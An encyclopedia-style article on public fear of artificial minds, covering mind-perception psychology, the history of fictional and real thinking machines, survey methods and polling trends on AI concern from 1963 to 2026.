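# Public fear of artificial minds and how it shapes responses to superintelligence

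## What does it mean to fear a mind for being inhuman?

Public fear of artificial minds is the unease many people report about machines that think, want or feel, or appear to. Psychologists study it through experiments on how people recognise minds. Pollsters have trouble separating it from other worries about artificial intelligence (AI), because a person who says AI frightens them may be thinking of job losses or of a machine that nobody can switch off.

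An artificial mind is a machine that has, or seems to its observers to have, mental capacities such as reasoning, wanting or feeling. Because this definition includes machines that only seem to have these capacities, researchers can study how people react to them without first settling whether any machine is conscious. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) study such reactions in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, where they call much the same group of systems "digital minds". Superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. This definition covers only performance, so a superintelligence might have no feelings at all. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

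A person can believe that superintelligence poses an existential risk without feeling uneasy around a talking machine, or find a chatbot creepy and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

### How people judge what has a mind

Mind perception is the act of attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. In the best-known account of it, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner showed website visitors 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, several adults and a robot named Kismet. In each survey, visitors compared pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. There were 78 possible pairs and 2,399 completed surveys. The psychologists averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a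 few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings.

Respondents' ratings fell along two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other items. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three more. Adult humans ranked at the top of both. According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents placed the agency of the robot Kismet between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old, and its experience at about the level of a dead person. They gave the dog far more experience than Kismet but less agency. They rated God, like Kismet, low on experience, but gave God much more agency.

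People's moral judgments about a character are related to where they place it on this map. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. People who see a machine as having agency but no experience therefore think it can deserve blame, but don't think they can wrong it.

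Ladak and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer machines and 975 American adults, on scales from 0 to 100. An adult human averaged 94 for agency and 97 for experience. The highest agency score for any AI was 39, for Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. ChatGPT's score for experience was not statistically different from a rock's. Yet the same people gave a self-driving Tesla about as much moral responsibility for harm as a chimpanzee, more than the mind they saw in the car would suggest. All the machines scored below an ant on agency. The apparent drop since Kismet is probably due to a change in method, because the older study compared characters with each other and the newer one asked about each separately.

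Some psychologists dispute the two-dimensional model. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the conclusion that people divide mental life into two parts "premature", and others have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions. The original data also give some reason for caution. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for only 8%. In the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), consciousness loads almost equally on both dimensions (0.71 and 0.69), and so does thought. The respondents were volunteers who had followed links from psychology sites. The model is still useful for describing what people attribute to a machine, even if people divide mental life into more than two parts.

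Sentience, the capacity to sense and to have good or bad feelings, is close in meaning to experience. Autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals and act without direction, is narrower than agency. The chess program AlphaZero plans superbly towards a goal its programmers set, so it has a good deal of agency in the psychologists' sense but hardly any autonomy.

### What "inhuman" can mean

The word "inhuman" can mean "not human" or "cruel", and speakers switch between the two meanings without noticing. Even people who mean only "not human" may be making any of several claims when they call a machine inhuman.

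People who call a machine inhuman may mean that it has no feelings. If so, nobody can wrong it or appeal to its pity. If this coldness is what people fear, a machine with warmth should frighten them less. But Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, suggested that a human-looking robot may unsettle people because it seems to have a human mind, in which case adding feelings would unsettle them more. Experiments can test whether giving a machine apparent feelings reduces or increases fear.

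Calling a mind inhuman can also mean that it has no body or no soul. The lack of a body already affects ratings of feeling, because hunger is the item most strongly tied to experience in the 2007 data, and a program without a body can hardly score well on it. No behaviour by the machine could refute the claim that it lacks a soul. That claim need not frighten anyone, since a believer may conclude that a soulless thing is merely a tool. Some people hold the opposite belief, techno-animism, that machines can have souls or spirits, which can also go with either affection or dread.

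The claim that a machine has alien goals is a prediction about what it will do. The machine's behavior can therefore count as evidence for or against the claim, and engineers could in principle make it false. A machine could have terrible goals or do exactly what its owners hoped, whether or not it is sentient. This is the sense of "inhuman" most closely linked to existential risk, because a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and has different goals from theirs would be dangerous even if it seemed pleasant.

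Finally, "inhuman" can simply mean "not one of us". Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people treat AI systems as an outgroup, and they mention "clankers", an online slur for robots. Every machine is "not one of us" by definition, so this trait can't be used to predict how any of them will behave. Comparing fear of AI to prejudice against foreigners has some force when people fear machines for this reason, but very little when they worry about the machines' goals.

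Some people instead fear artificial minds that are too much like ours. The killer robots in films have human motives, such as the desire to rebel or take revenge. A person who expects a computer to resent its owner is anthropomorphising it, which means attributing human traits or motives to something that is not human.

### Four fears that one answer can hide

Worry about AI takes at least four forms, and a general question in a survey will catch all of them at once.

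- People may fear harm by other people who use AI, for fraud, surveillance or war. The machine's mind plays no part in this. Distrust of the companies that build AI often goes with it.
- They may fear harm by a machine that acts on its own, against the wishes of its makers or without their knowledge.
- They may fear the loss of work, or of the standing that comes from being good at something.
- They may feel uneasy at the machine's nature, in one of the senses of "inhuman" above, even when they have no particular harm in view.

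Social psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish two kinds of threat, which helps to sort these fears. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to life, safety, jobs or resources. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to identity, values or, in the case of machines, the special place of humans. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) compares the two and concludes that realistic threats set groups against each other, though its evidence comes from simulating people with AI agents.

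"Realistic" here describes what is at stake, not how likely the danger is. Misuse is plainly a realistic threat, and so is a machine that kills people on its own initiative. Unease at a machine's nature is mostly symbolic. Losing work to a machine is both, since a translator replaced by a program loses her income and a reason to think her skill remarkable. Pauketat and colleagues report earlier research in which merely describing a robot as autonomous raised both kinds of perceived threat, to safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness.

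*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) shows how a measurement can blend different fears. It examines a widely used index of "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence", which other researchers had built from four questions in an American survey of fears. The questions asked how afraid people were of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people at work, "artificial intelligence", and people trusting AI to do work. About a quarter of Americans had a heightened score, but because the index adds the answers together, a trucker afraid for his job and a film-goer afraid of robot rebellion could get the same score.

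Kieslich and colleagues also argue that fear follows from a perceived threat. In their example, someone who has applied for a loan that an AI system will approve or reject fears being refused and is unlikely to fear the computer itself. That seems right about loans, but it doesn't explain as well why someone might recoil from a machine that has done nothing and threatens nothing, unless losing human uniqueness counts as a harm. The idea of symbolic threat is meant to include that kind of harm.

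One way to detect unease at a machine's nature is to ask how people would respond to it if it posed no practical harm. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came close to this by asking Americans to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% chose the reader that the question had described as less accurate. They may have wanted a human for its own sake, or they may not have believed the premise, and the poll cannot separate the two.

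A person can also hold more than one of these fears. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. He then brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

### How to read a poll

A poll can measure what a population thinks only if its sample is representative, meaning that the people in it resemble the population closely enough for their answers to stand in for everyone's. The Quinnipiac University Poll tries to achieve this by dialling random telephone numbers, so that everybody has an equal chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. The 2007 study of mind perception had no such sample, so it is poor evidence of how many Americans think a robot can plan, though it is good evidence of how ratings correlate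 with one another.

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck, and the margin of error expresses how much. For a percentage p in a sample of n people, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally publish the margin for that case. For Quinnipiac's March survey of 1,397 respondents, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,397), or about 0.026 (2.6 percentage points).

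Quinnipiac published a margin of error of ±3.3 points, about 1.26 times what the simple formula gives for its 1,397 interviews. The difference comes from weighting. Some groups answer the telephone less than others, so pollsters count answers from under-represented groups for more and answers from over-represented groups for less. This corrects the make-up of the sample but makes the estimate less stable, because a few people can have a large influence on the result. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect. Squaring 1.26 gives a design effect of roughly 1.6, so the 1,397 interviews carried about as much information as 880 unweighted ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its own survey of 1,320 adults, with a margin of ±3.48 points where the simple formula gives ±2.7.

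Not all pollsters make this correction. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) was published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It reports a margin of ±2.2 points for 2,000 weighted interviews, which is the result of the simple formula without the design effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2016) also left the design effect out of its margins, so its older results look more precise than they were. Subgroups have even larger margins of error, such as 4.3 points for the 800 employed adults in the March survey. A comparison between two polls includes the sampling error of both, so if each has a margin of 3.3 points, a change of less than about 4.7 points could easily be due to chance.

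The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, not wording effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question is phrased. In September 2026, for example, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans thought AI should be stopped completely. At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. These results are compatible, because a conditional halt that applies only to powerful systems is much milder than an end to AI.

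Forced choices have a similar effect. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. The 33% leaves out people who worry about both but more about humans, so it may understate how many Americans worry about machines acting on their own. When CBS News asked about the two dangers without making people choose, most respondents worried about both.

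People can also agree with a statement without caring much about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. In a survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities said it of the environment and the economy. Respondents didn't have to choose between these aims, so their answers don't show which one they would give up. Asking people to name the country's most important problem, or to choose between candidates, comes closer to measuring salience.

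People can similarly expect AI to do harm without feeling personally threatened. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all.

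## How old is the fear of thinking machines?

Stories about artificial servants that turn dangerous are centuries older than the computer. The record of what ordinary people thought about thinking machines starts only in 1963, when Robert S. Lee, a researcher at IBM, asked a national sample of Americans to respond to a list of statements about "electronic brain machines." All earlier evidence comes from writers, who were not a representative sample of the public.

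### What the stories made frightening

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Later storytellers in central Europe made the golem a servant that grew too strong. In the version Jacob Grimm printed in 1808, the maker destroys his golem by rubbing a letter off its forehead, and the collapsing clay crushes him. The golem is strong but lacks judgment, and its maker loses control of it even though it bears nobody a grudge.

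The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is very different. He learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family, reads *Paradise Lost*, and starts killing only after his maker and everyone else he approaches have rejected him. He asks Victor Frankenstein for a mate. Frankenstein agrees, then tears the half-finished female apart because he fears that their children could threaten humanity. The creature isn't a machine. He feels more than most of the people around him, and readers have reason to fear his resentment.

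Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals ever had, with people as their breeders, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat people well, since the machines would need human care and would have no greed or jealousy. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke, and Butler reworked it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machines. But of all these writers he comes nearest to the modern worry about superintelligence, because he describes people losing control by depending on machines a little more each year, which can happen even if the machines have no malice or feelings.

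The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, and is based on *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. The play's robots have bodies of artificial flesh, and a factory sells them as cheap workers and soldiers. A woman who pities them persuades a scientist to make them more like people. After they acquire something like feelings, they revolt and kill every human except one. The danger in the play comes from the robots' enslavement.

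Isaac Asimov found this plot tiresome. In his stories of the 1940s he gave robots built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human, and his characters call the public's dread of robots a "Frankenstein complex". The word "complex" implies that the causes of the fear lie in the people who feel it. In Asimov's plots they usually do, and the robot turns out to be harmless. The name fits Shelley's novel less well, because everyone in it who fears the creature after his first murder is right to do so.

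This tradition contains different fears rather than a single "Frankenstein fear." The golem and Butler's engines are dangerous without feeling anything, whereas Shelley's creature and Čapek's robots become dangerous because they feel. Together, the four examples don't show whether a machine with emotions would be preferable to one without.

### Turing's two objections

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, addressed unease about thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He listed nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, and two of them concern what people want to believe more than what machines can do.

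The "theological objection" holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing replied in theological terms that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it. The same reasoning applies to a machine. Engineers who built one would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents are when they have children, since in both cases people only provide a home for a soul that God creates. Turing added that he thought little of theological arguments, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus.

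Turing's reply shows only that someone who believes in an omnipotent God can't rule out machines with souls merely by saying that souls come from God. A believer can still hold that God has chosen not to give souls to machines, and his only argument against that is that nobody could know it.

The "heads in the sand" objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing remarked that people seldom say this openly, though it affects most people who think about the subject. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that humans must be superior, because then they would be in no danger of losing their commanding position. He guessed that the feeling would be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief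 in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection was substantial enough to refute, and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate."

Turing was right that dread is no evidence about what machines can do. The dread could still be justified, and he didn't claim otherwise. In a 1951 talk, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

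His guess about intellectuals is an empirical claim, and pollsters later gathered evidence that bears on it.

### The electronic brain in the news

By the time Lee ran his survey, Americans had been reading about "electronic brains" for more than a decade, and computers were arriving in workplaces. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Many people therefore met the idea of a thinking machine at the same time as the idea of a machine that would take their job, which may be one reason the two worries have been so hard to separate since.

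The most serious warning came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed machines that learn to play games and can beat the people who programmed them. He imagined a government putting such a machine in charge of a push-button nuclear war. The machine would follow its rules towards whatever its programmers had defined as victory, even if humanity did not survive. Because it worked so fast, its operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Like Butler's warning, Wiener's does not depend on the machine having feelings. Wiener had read Butler. According to Hong, he distinguished the machines of Butler's day from those of his own, which had some capacity for thought and could exceed their designers' limitations.

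Magazine writers disagreed about how much of this to believe. Burck (1964), in *Fortune*'s *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, reasoned that a computer that surpassed human brainpower in the broad sense would also make better judgments, and so would have outwitted us. Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, from the same decade, said that the computer had no independent judgment, creativity or imagination. Darrach (1970) wrote in *Life* about Shaky, a wheeled robot with a television camera that could slowly find its way around rooms furnished with large blocks. He claimed it had circuits corresponding to sensation, reason, language, memory and ego, and behaved "very much like a rudimentary person".

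*The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) reports a survey of computer users, some of whom feared that thinking itself and the aesthetic appeal of science might suffer. The heaviest users were the most convinced that they would use computers more.

Hong argues that critics in the 1960s responded to intelligent machines by claiming that emotions and feelings, rather than intelligence, make people special. In terms of mind perception, they granted machines agency but reserved experience for humans. If he is right, the low experience scores that respondents later gave Kismet and ChatGPT fit a defence of human specialness that writers were already making forty years before Kismet was rated.

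### Lee's two attitudes

In 1963, Lee's interviewers read 20 statements about computers to about 3,000 American adults and asked how far they agreed with each. Lee ran a factor analysis on the answers and published the results in his article *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* in 1970.

One group of statements described what Lee called a "beneficial tool of man". People who agreed that the machines would help bring about a better way of life for the average man also tended to agree that they would speed up scientific progress, free people for more interesting work, and be important to the space programme. Another group described an "awesome thinking machine", with statements that the machines can think as a human being thinks, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they may some day be running our lives for us, and that they are "kind of strange and frightening". Lee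 saw a sense of inferiority in these answers, illustrated by another statement, "They sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people."

His main finding was that the two attitudes were independent. Two opinions are statistically independent when knowing that someone holds one of them doesn't help you to guess whether they hold the other. In symbols,

P(approves and is uneasy) = P(approves) × P(is uneasy)

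In a hypothetical population, 70% of people think computers are beneficial and 40% find them uncanny. If the two views are independent, 28% of people (0.70 × 0.40) hold both, and unease is equally common, at 40%, among those who approve of computers and those who don't. If unease were just the opposite of approval, hardly anyone would hold both views.

Later polls that ask whether someone feels positive or negative about computers therefore combine two attitudes into a single scale. Someone who finds computers both wonderful and alarming may tick the middle box, and so may someone who has barely thought about them.

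The word "independent" needs some caution, because researchers often extract factors with a method that forces them to be uncorrelated. Noble and O'Connor used one such method, varimax rotation, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, for which they put many of Lee's statements to Australian library users in 1984. The zero correlation is then an assumption, and the finding is that two uncorrelated factors describe the answers reasonably well. This is still informative, because a single scale running from fear to approval would have produced one factor, with the hopeful statements at one end and the fearful ones at the other.

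Another problem is that some people agree with whatever statement they are given. Agreeing with any of Lee's statements, hopeful or fearful, raised the score for that attitude, so an agreeable respondent would score high on both attitudes and a contrary one low on both. If approval really did go with slightly less fear, this tendency could have cancelled the relation and made the two attitudes look independent. The phrase "electronic brain machines" may also have raised scores on the thinking-machine attitude, since it describes the machines as brains.

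None of this makes the thinking-machine attitude an artefact. In 1963 very few Americans had touched a computer, yet many had a connected set of beliefs about computers as autonomous minds, separate from their beliefs about the machines' uses. The list included a statement that the machines create unemployment, but the attitude Lee described was mainly about machines as minds, including what they are, what they can do and what that means for people. It combines the belief that these machines think, fear of them, and something close to admiration (they stagger the imagination), and people can hold any of these without the others.

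### Surveys of the 1970s and 1980s

Later researchers asked more about what computers did than about what they were. Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay, political scientists at Berkeley, commissioned hour-long interviews with 980 Californians in 1972 and described the results in *They watch and wonder* (1973).

Respondents judged whether each of five technologies had made life better or worse. For automated factories, 64% said better and 19% said worse. People were almost evenly split on the atomic bomb. When La Porte and Metlay returned in 1974 with a new sample of 316, they added computers to the list. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (1974) reports that 73% thought computers had made life better and 14.5% thought they had made it worse, about the same as for television and the contraceptive pill. The simple margin of error for a sample of that size is about five points.

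Of ten public concerns, the privacy of personal records was the only one that more of the Californians expected further technology to harm (42%) than to help (32%). They objected to what officials and companies might do with computerized files, so this concern belongs with fear of misuse.

Thinking machines barely figure in this work. In 1972 the interviewers asked people, without suggesting answers, what had changed most in the average citizen's life since 1945, and almost half named something technological. The researchers sorted those answers into eight categories, which included medicine, the space programme, television and pollution, but not computers. They also asked about twelve future technologies, including genetic engineering, trips to other planets and computer data banks, but not thinking machines. Respondents therefore had little chance to express a fear of such machines, though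 their unprompted answers suggest that few were thinking about electronic brains.

Between February and July 1975, the magazine *Creative Computing* surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany, about a third of whom were trained or experienced in using computers. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports that about 85% agreed that computers would improve education. Among adults, 37% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 50% disagreed. A 1971 survey for *Time* and a federation of computing societies had found 54% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. *Creative Computing* interpreted the difference as a "rather positive shift in attitude", but it may equally reflect who answers a computer magazine's questionnaire.

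Younger respondents were more pessimistic than adults. Only 54% expected computers to improve health care, compared with 79% of adults, and they were less willing to agree that a computer is "a tool just like a hammer or lathe". Ahl wondered whether they were more fearful because they saw computers taking over decisions that people used to make, while adults saw a machine for dull, repetitive work. That explanation would fit Lee's second attitude, but the survey had no question that could test it.

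A national survey by the pollster Louis Harris fits the Californian pattern. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy, and 80% thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. The most favourable groups included younger adults, liberals and people with a college education. In California in 1972, however, strong liberals had been the most sceptical group, with 40% judging that the five technologies had on balance made life worse, compared with 14% of strong conservatives. In the magazine's survey, the young were the ones with doubts. No group was consistently hostile to computers over these years. The favourable views of college-educated people also don't support Turing's guess that intellectuals would object most,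 although Harris asked about the uses of computers and Turing was talking about whether they could have minds.

Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, came closer to Turing's subject. He gave 121 students at the University of Illinois 100 statements about computers in ten areas of life, with answers on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher is more hostile. The overall average was 4.04, almost neutral. Averages by area ranged from 3.3 for criminal justice, which mostly meant keeping records, to 5.2 for counselling. Medicine and education were also on the hostile side. Wagman suggested that computers injure the pride of professionals who believe their judgment is unique, much as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud injured the pride of humanity. He interpreted two of his five factors as worry about control by machines and worry about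 the loss of human uniqueness, the second of which is a symbolic threat. His averages are more reliable than his factors, because 121 people are far too few for a stable factor analysis of 100 statements.

Perry Morrison put Lee's questions to students at the University of New England in New South Wales, Australia, and published the results in 1983. The beneficial-tool factor had accounted for the most variance in Lee's data, but the largest factor in Morrison's combined fears about computers' reliability and power over people's lives with fears that they would destroy jobs and dehumanise people. Morrison thought attitudes might have soured since the 1960s.

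His result can't show that, because the variance a factor accounts for measures how much people differ along it, not where the average person stands. If everyone in a room were equally terrified of computers, fear would account for no variance. Morrison's students disagreed mostly about the dangers, while Lee's adults had disagreed mostly about the benefits. The two samples were also taken twenty years apart, on opposite sides of an ocean, and only one consisted of students.

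In Noble and O'Connor's library survey at the same Australian university, distrust was again the largest factor, accounting for 17.9% of the variance against 13.9% for positive acceptance. One of the statements most closely tied to distrust was that computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". Yet the 271 respondents on average rejected that statement quite firmly, and 95.6% of them accepted the computerised catalogue they had just been using.

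The attitudes associated with awe had also changed. Lee's respondents in 1963 had associated awe with the autonomous thinking machine. Among the library users, agreement that computers are so amazing that they stagger the imagination went mainly with approval (a loading of 0.57, against 0.28 on distrust). This is only one sample, and the researchers had mixed Lee's statements with others, but the result is what one would expect if people who use a machine every week stop finding it eerie while still being impressed by it.

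### People who confided in a program

While Lee's data was still unpublished, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was learning how people behaved with a machine that seemed to listen. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, and described it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks as questions.

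ELIZA followed simple rules. It scanned the typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It then split the sentence around that word, swapped "my" for "your" and "I" for "you", and put the pieces into a reply template. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could answer "Your boyfriend made you come here" and leave her to continue. When it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum had the program play a therapist because a therapist can ask what a patient means by "boat" without seeming ignorant.

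In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build his conversational program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Other users objected when he proposed recording their conversations, because they considered them private. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients. These responses appalled Weizenbaum, who concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people.

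These are anecdotes from one laboratory, told by a man who had become a critic of his own field, and nobody counted how many users reacted differently. Some firmer evidence comes from medicine. In 1977, R. W. Lucas and colleagues reported that patients with alcohol-related illnesses admitted to more drinking when questioned by a computer than by psychiatrists.

Weizenbaum took such behaviour to mean that people mistook the program for someone who understood them. But people may also confide in a machine because they are sure nobody is there to judge them. His secretary sent him out of the room, and the users who objected to recordings were worried about him reading them. If so, a machine's lack of a mind is an attraction, at least for people with something embarrassing to say.

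The Illinois students, who thought counselling the worst of ten uses for a computer, were answering a hypothetical question, whereas ELIZA's users were talking to a real program. Surveys about imagined machines may overstate how much people would recoil from real ones, though someone who has confided in a program can still find the idea of thinking machines frightening afterwards.

### From newspapers to robots, 1986 to 2019

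National surveys about thinking machines are scarce between the 1980s and the 2010s, but newspapers fill part of the gap. For their 2017 paper *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz collected every paragraph about AI in the *New York Times* from 1986 to mid-2016 and paid online workers to rate each one for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout the period, by roughly two or three to one. In the pessimistic coverage, worries about losing control of AI, about jobs and about ethics all grew in the later years.

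Despite its title, the paper measures what journalists wrote. Its findings are still evidence against the idea that steadily alarmist press coverage made the public afraid, at least among that newspaper's readers.

In Europe, polling resumed with the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys on robots, which had more than 26,000 respondents in each of three rounds. The share with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel pooled the three rounds in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019) and found that attitudes had worsened, most of all towards robots at work. Part of the last drop may be due to a change in the question's wording, from "robots" in the earlier rounds to "robots and artificial intelligence" in 2017.

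Jobs were a large part of the worry, and about seven in ten Europeans agreed in both 2012 and 2017 that robots take people's work. But when interviewers asked in 2012 where robots should be banned, 60% chose the care of children, elderly people and the disabled, by far the most common answer. People were happy to see robots in space and in factories. The ranking resembles Wagman's, in that people approved of machines for calculation and heavy lifting but rejected them for jobs that involve caring about somebody. Fear for carers' jobs could explain some of this, but it can't easily explain why factories, where robots had replaced people, ranked among the most acceptable places for them.

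Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). They described four common hopes and four common fears about AI, and asked how each made people feel. Only one of the eight, AI making daily life easier, produced more excitement than concern. Even the hope of much longer lives worried people more than it pleased them. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The stories people knew best were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans.

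These surveys, from 1963 to 2019, used different questions and sampled different populations, so their results can't be combined into a single trend. In 2021, the Pew Research Center began the first long American series with constant wording.

### Did the stories cause the fear?

Asimov thought the public got its fear of robots partly from fiction, and people who dismiss warnings about AI often blame films. The best evidence that fiction played a part is that most of Lee's respondents had never seen a computer, so their picture of a limitless, autonomous thinking machine must have come from somewhere other than experience. Lee thought it resembled science fiction. The other obvious source is the news, where reporters had called computers "brains" since the 1940s.

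Stories about artificial minds are older than the machines. Writers used similar plots for creatures of clay and flesh, for steam engines and for electronics, which suggests that they drew on worries people already had about servants, children, workers and anything else that people make or command and can't fully control. Čapek's audience, for example, already understood uprisings before seeing one by robots. Some people also feared thinking machines for reasons that don't depend on any story. Wiener's argument about the war machine would hold without Butler's work, although Butler gave him a familiar way to introduce it.

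Hong lists two films in which a computer turns on people, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus* (1970). A few years later, 73% of Californians said that computers had made life better, but this figure does not show whether the films made people afraid. Lee had found that approval of the computer as a tool is a poor guide to whether someone fears it as a mind, so the films could have frightened half the state without changing the figure. To detect an effect, pollsters would have had to repeat his thinking-machine statements before and after the films came out, with the same kind of sample. *Changes in entry-level university students' attitudes to computers from 1985 to 1997* (Clarke and Finnie, 1998) did repeat a modified version of his questions, but with two groups of first-year students twelve years apart, and too much else had changed in that time to isolate the effect of any story.

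Comparing film-goers with other people doesn't settle the question either, since people who dislike robots may avoid films about them or seek them out. Comparing countries is more promising. Japan is the usual test case because it has popular stories of friendly robots, but it also differs from the United States in many other ways.

The clearest evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to read a story and measure their attitudes some weeks later. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did a small version of this in 2015, in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*. Visitors who read a short story about a humanlike robot before meeting one found it less eerie than visitors who read a plain information leaflet. So fiction can make people less afraid of a machine, at least briefly. Nobody has shown that a lifetime of frightening stories makes people more afraid.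 The stories probably gave an older unease its characters and vocabulary, and matter most to people who have no other source of information, which was nearly everyone in 1963.

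## How worried is the public now, and about what?

Slightly more than half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew has asked a national sample every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned.

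| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Over the same period, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. The other changes in the national figure are small enough to be due to chance. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of ±1.8 points, so two surveys like it could differ by about 2.5 points without any change in opinion.

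A change in the question's wording did not cause the jump in concern. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the wording for every round, and only the 2021 version differs. That version began by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Pew had dropped the description by December 2022, when concern was still at 38%.

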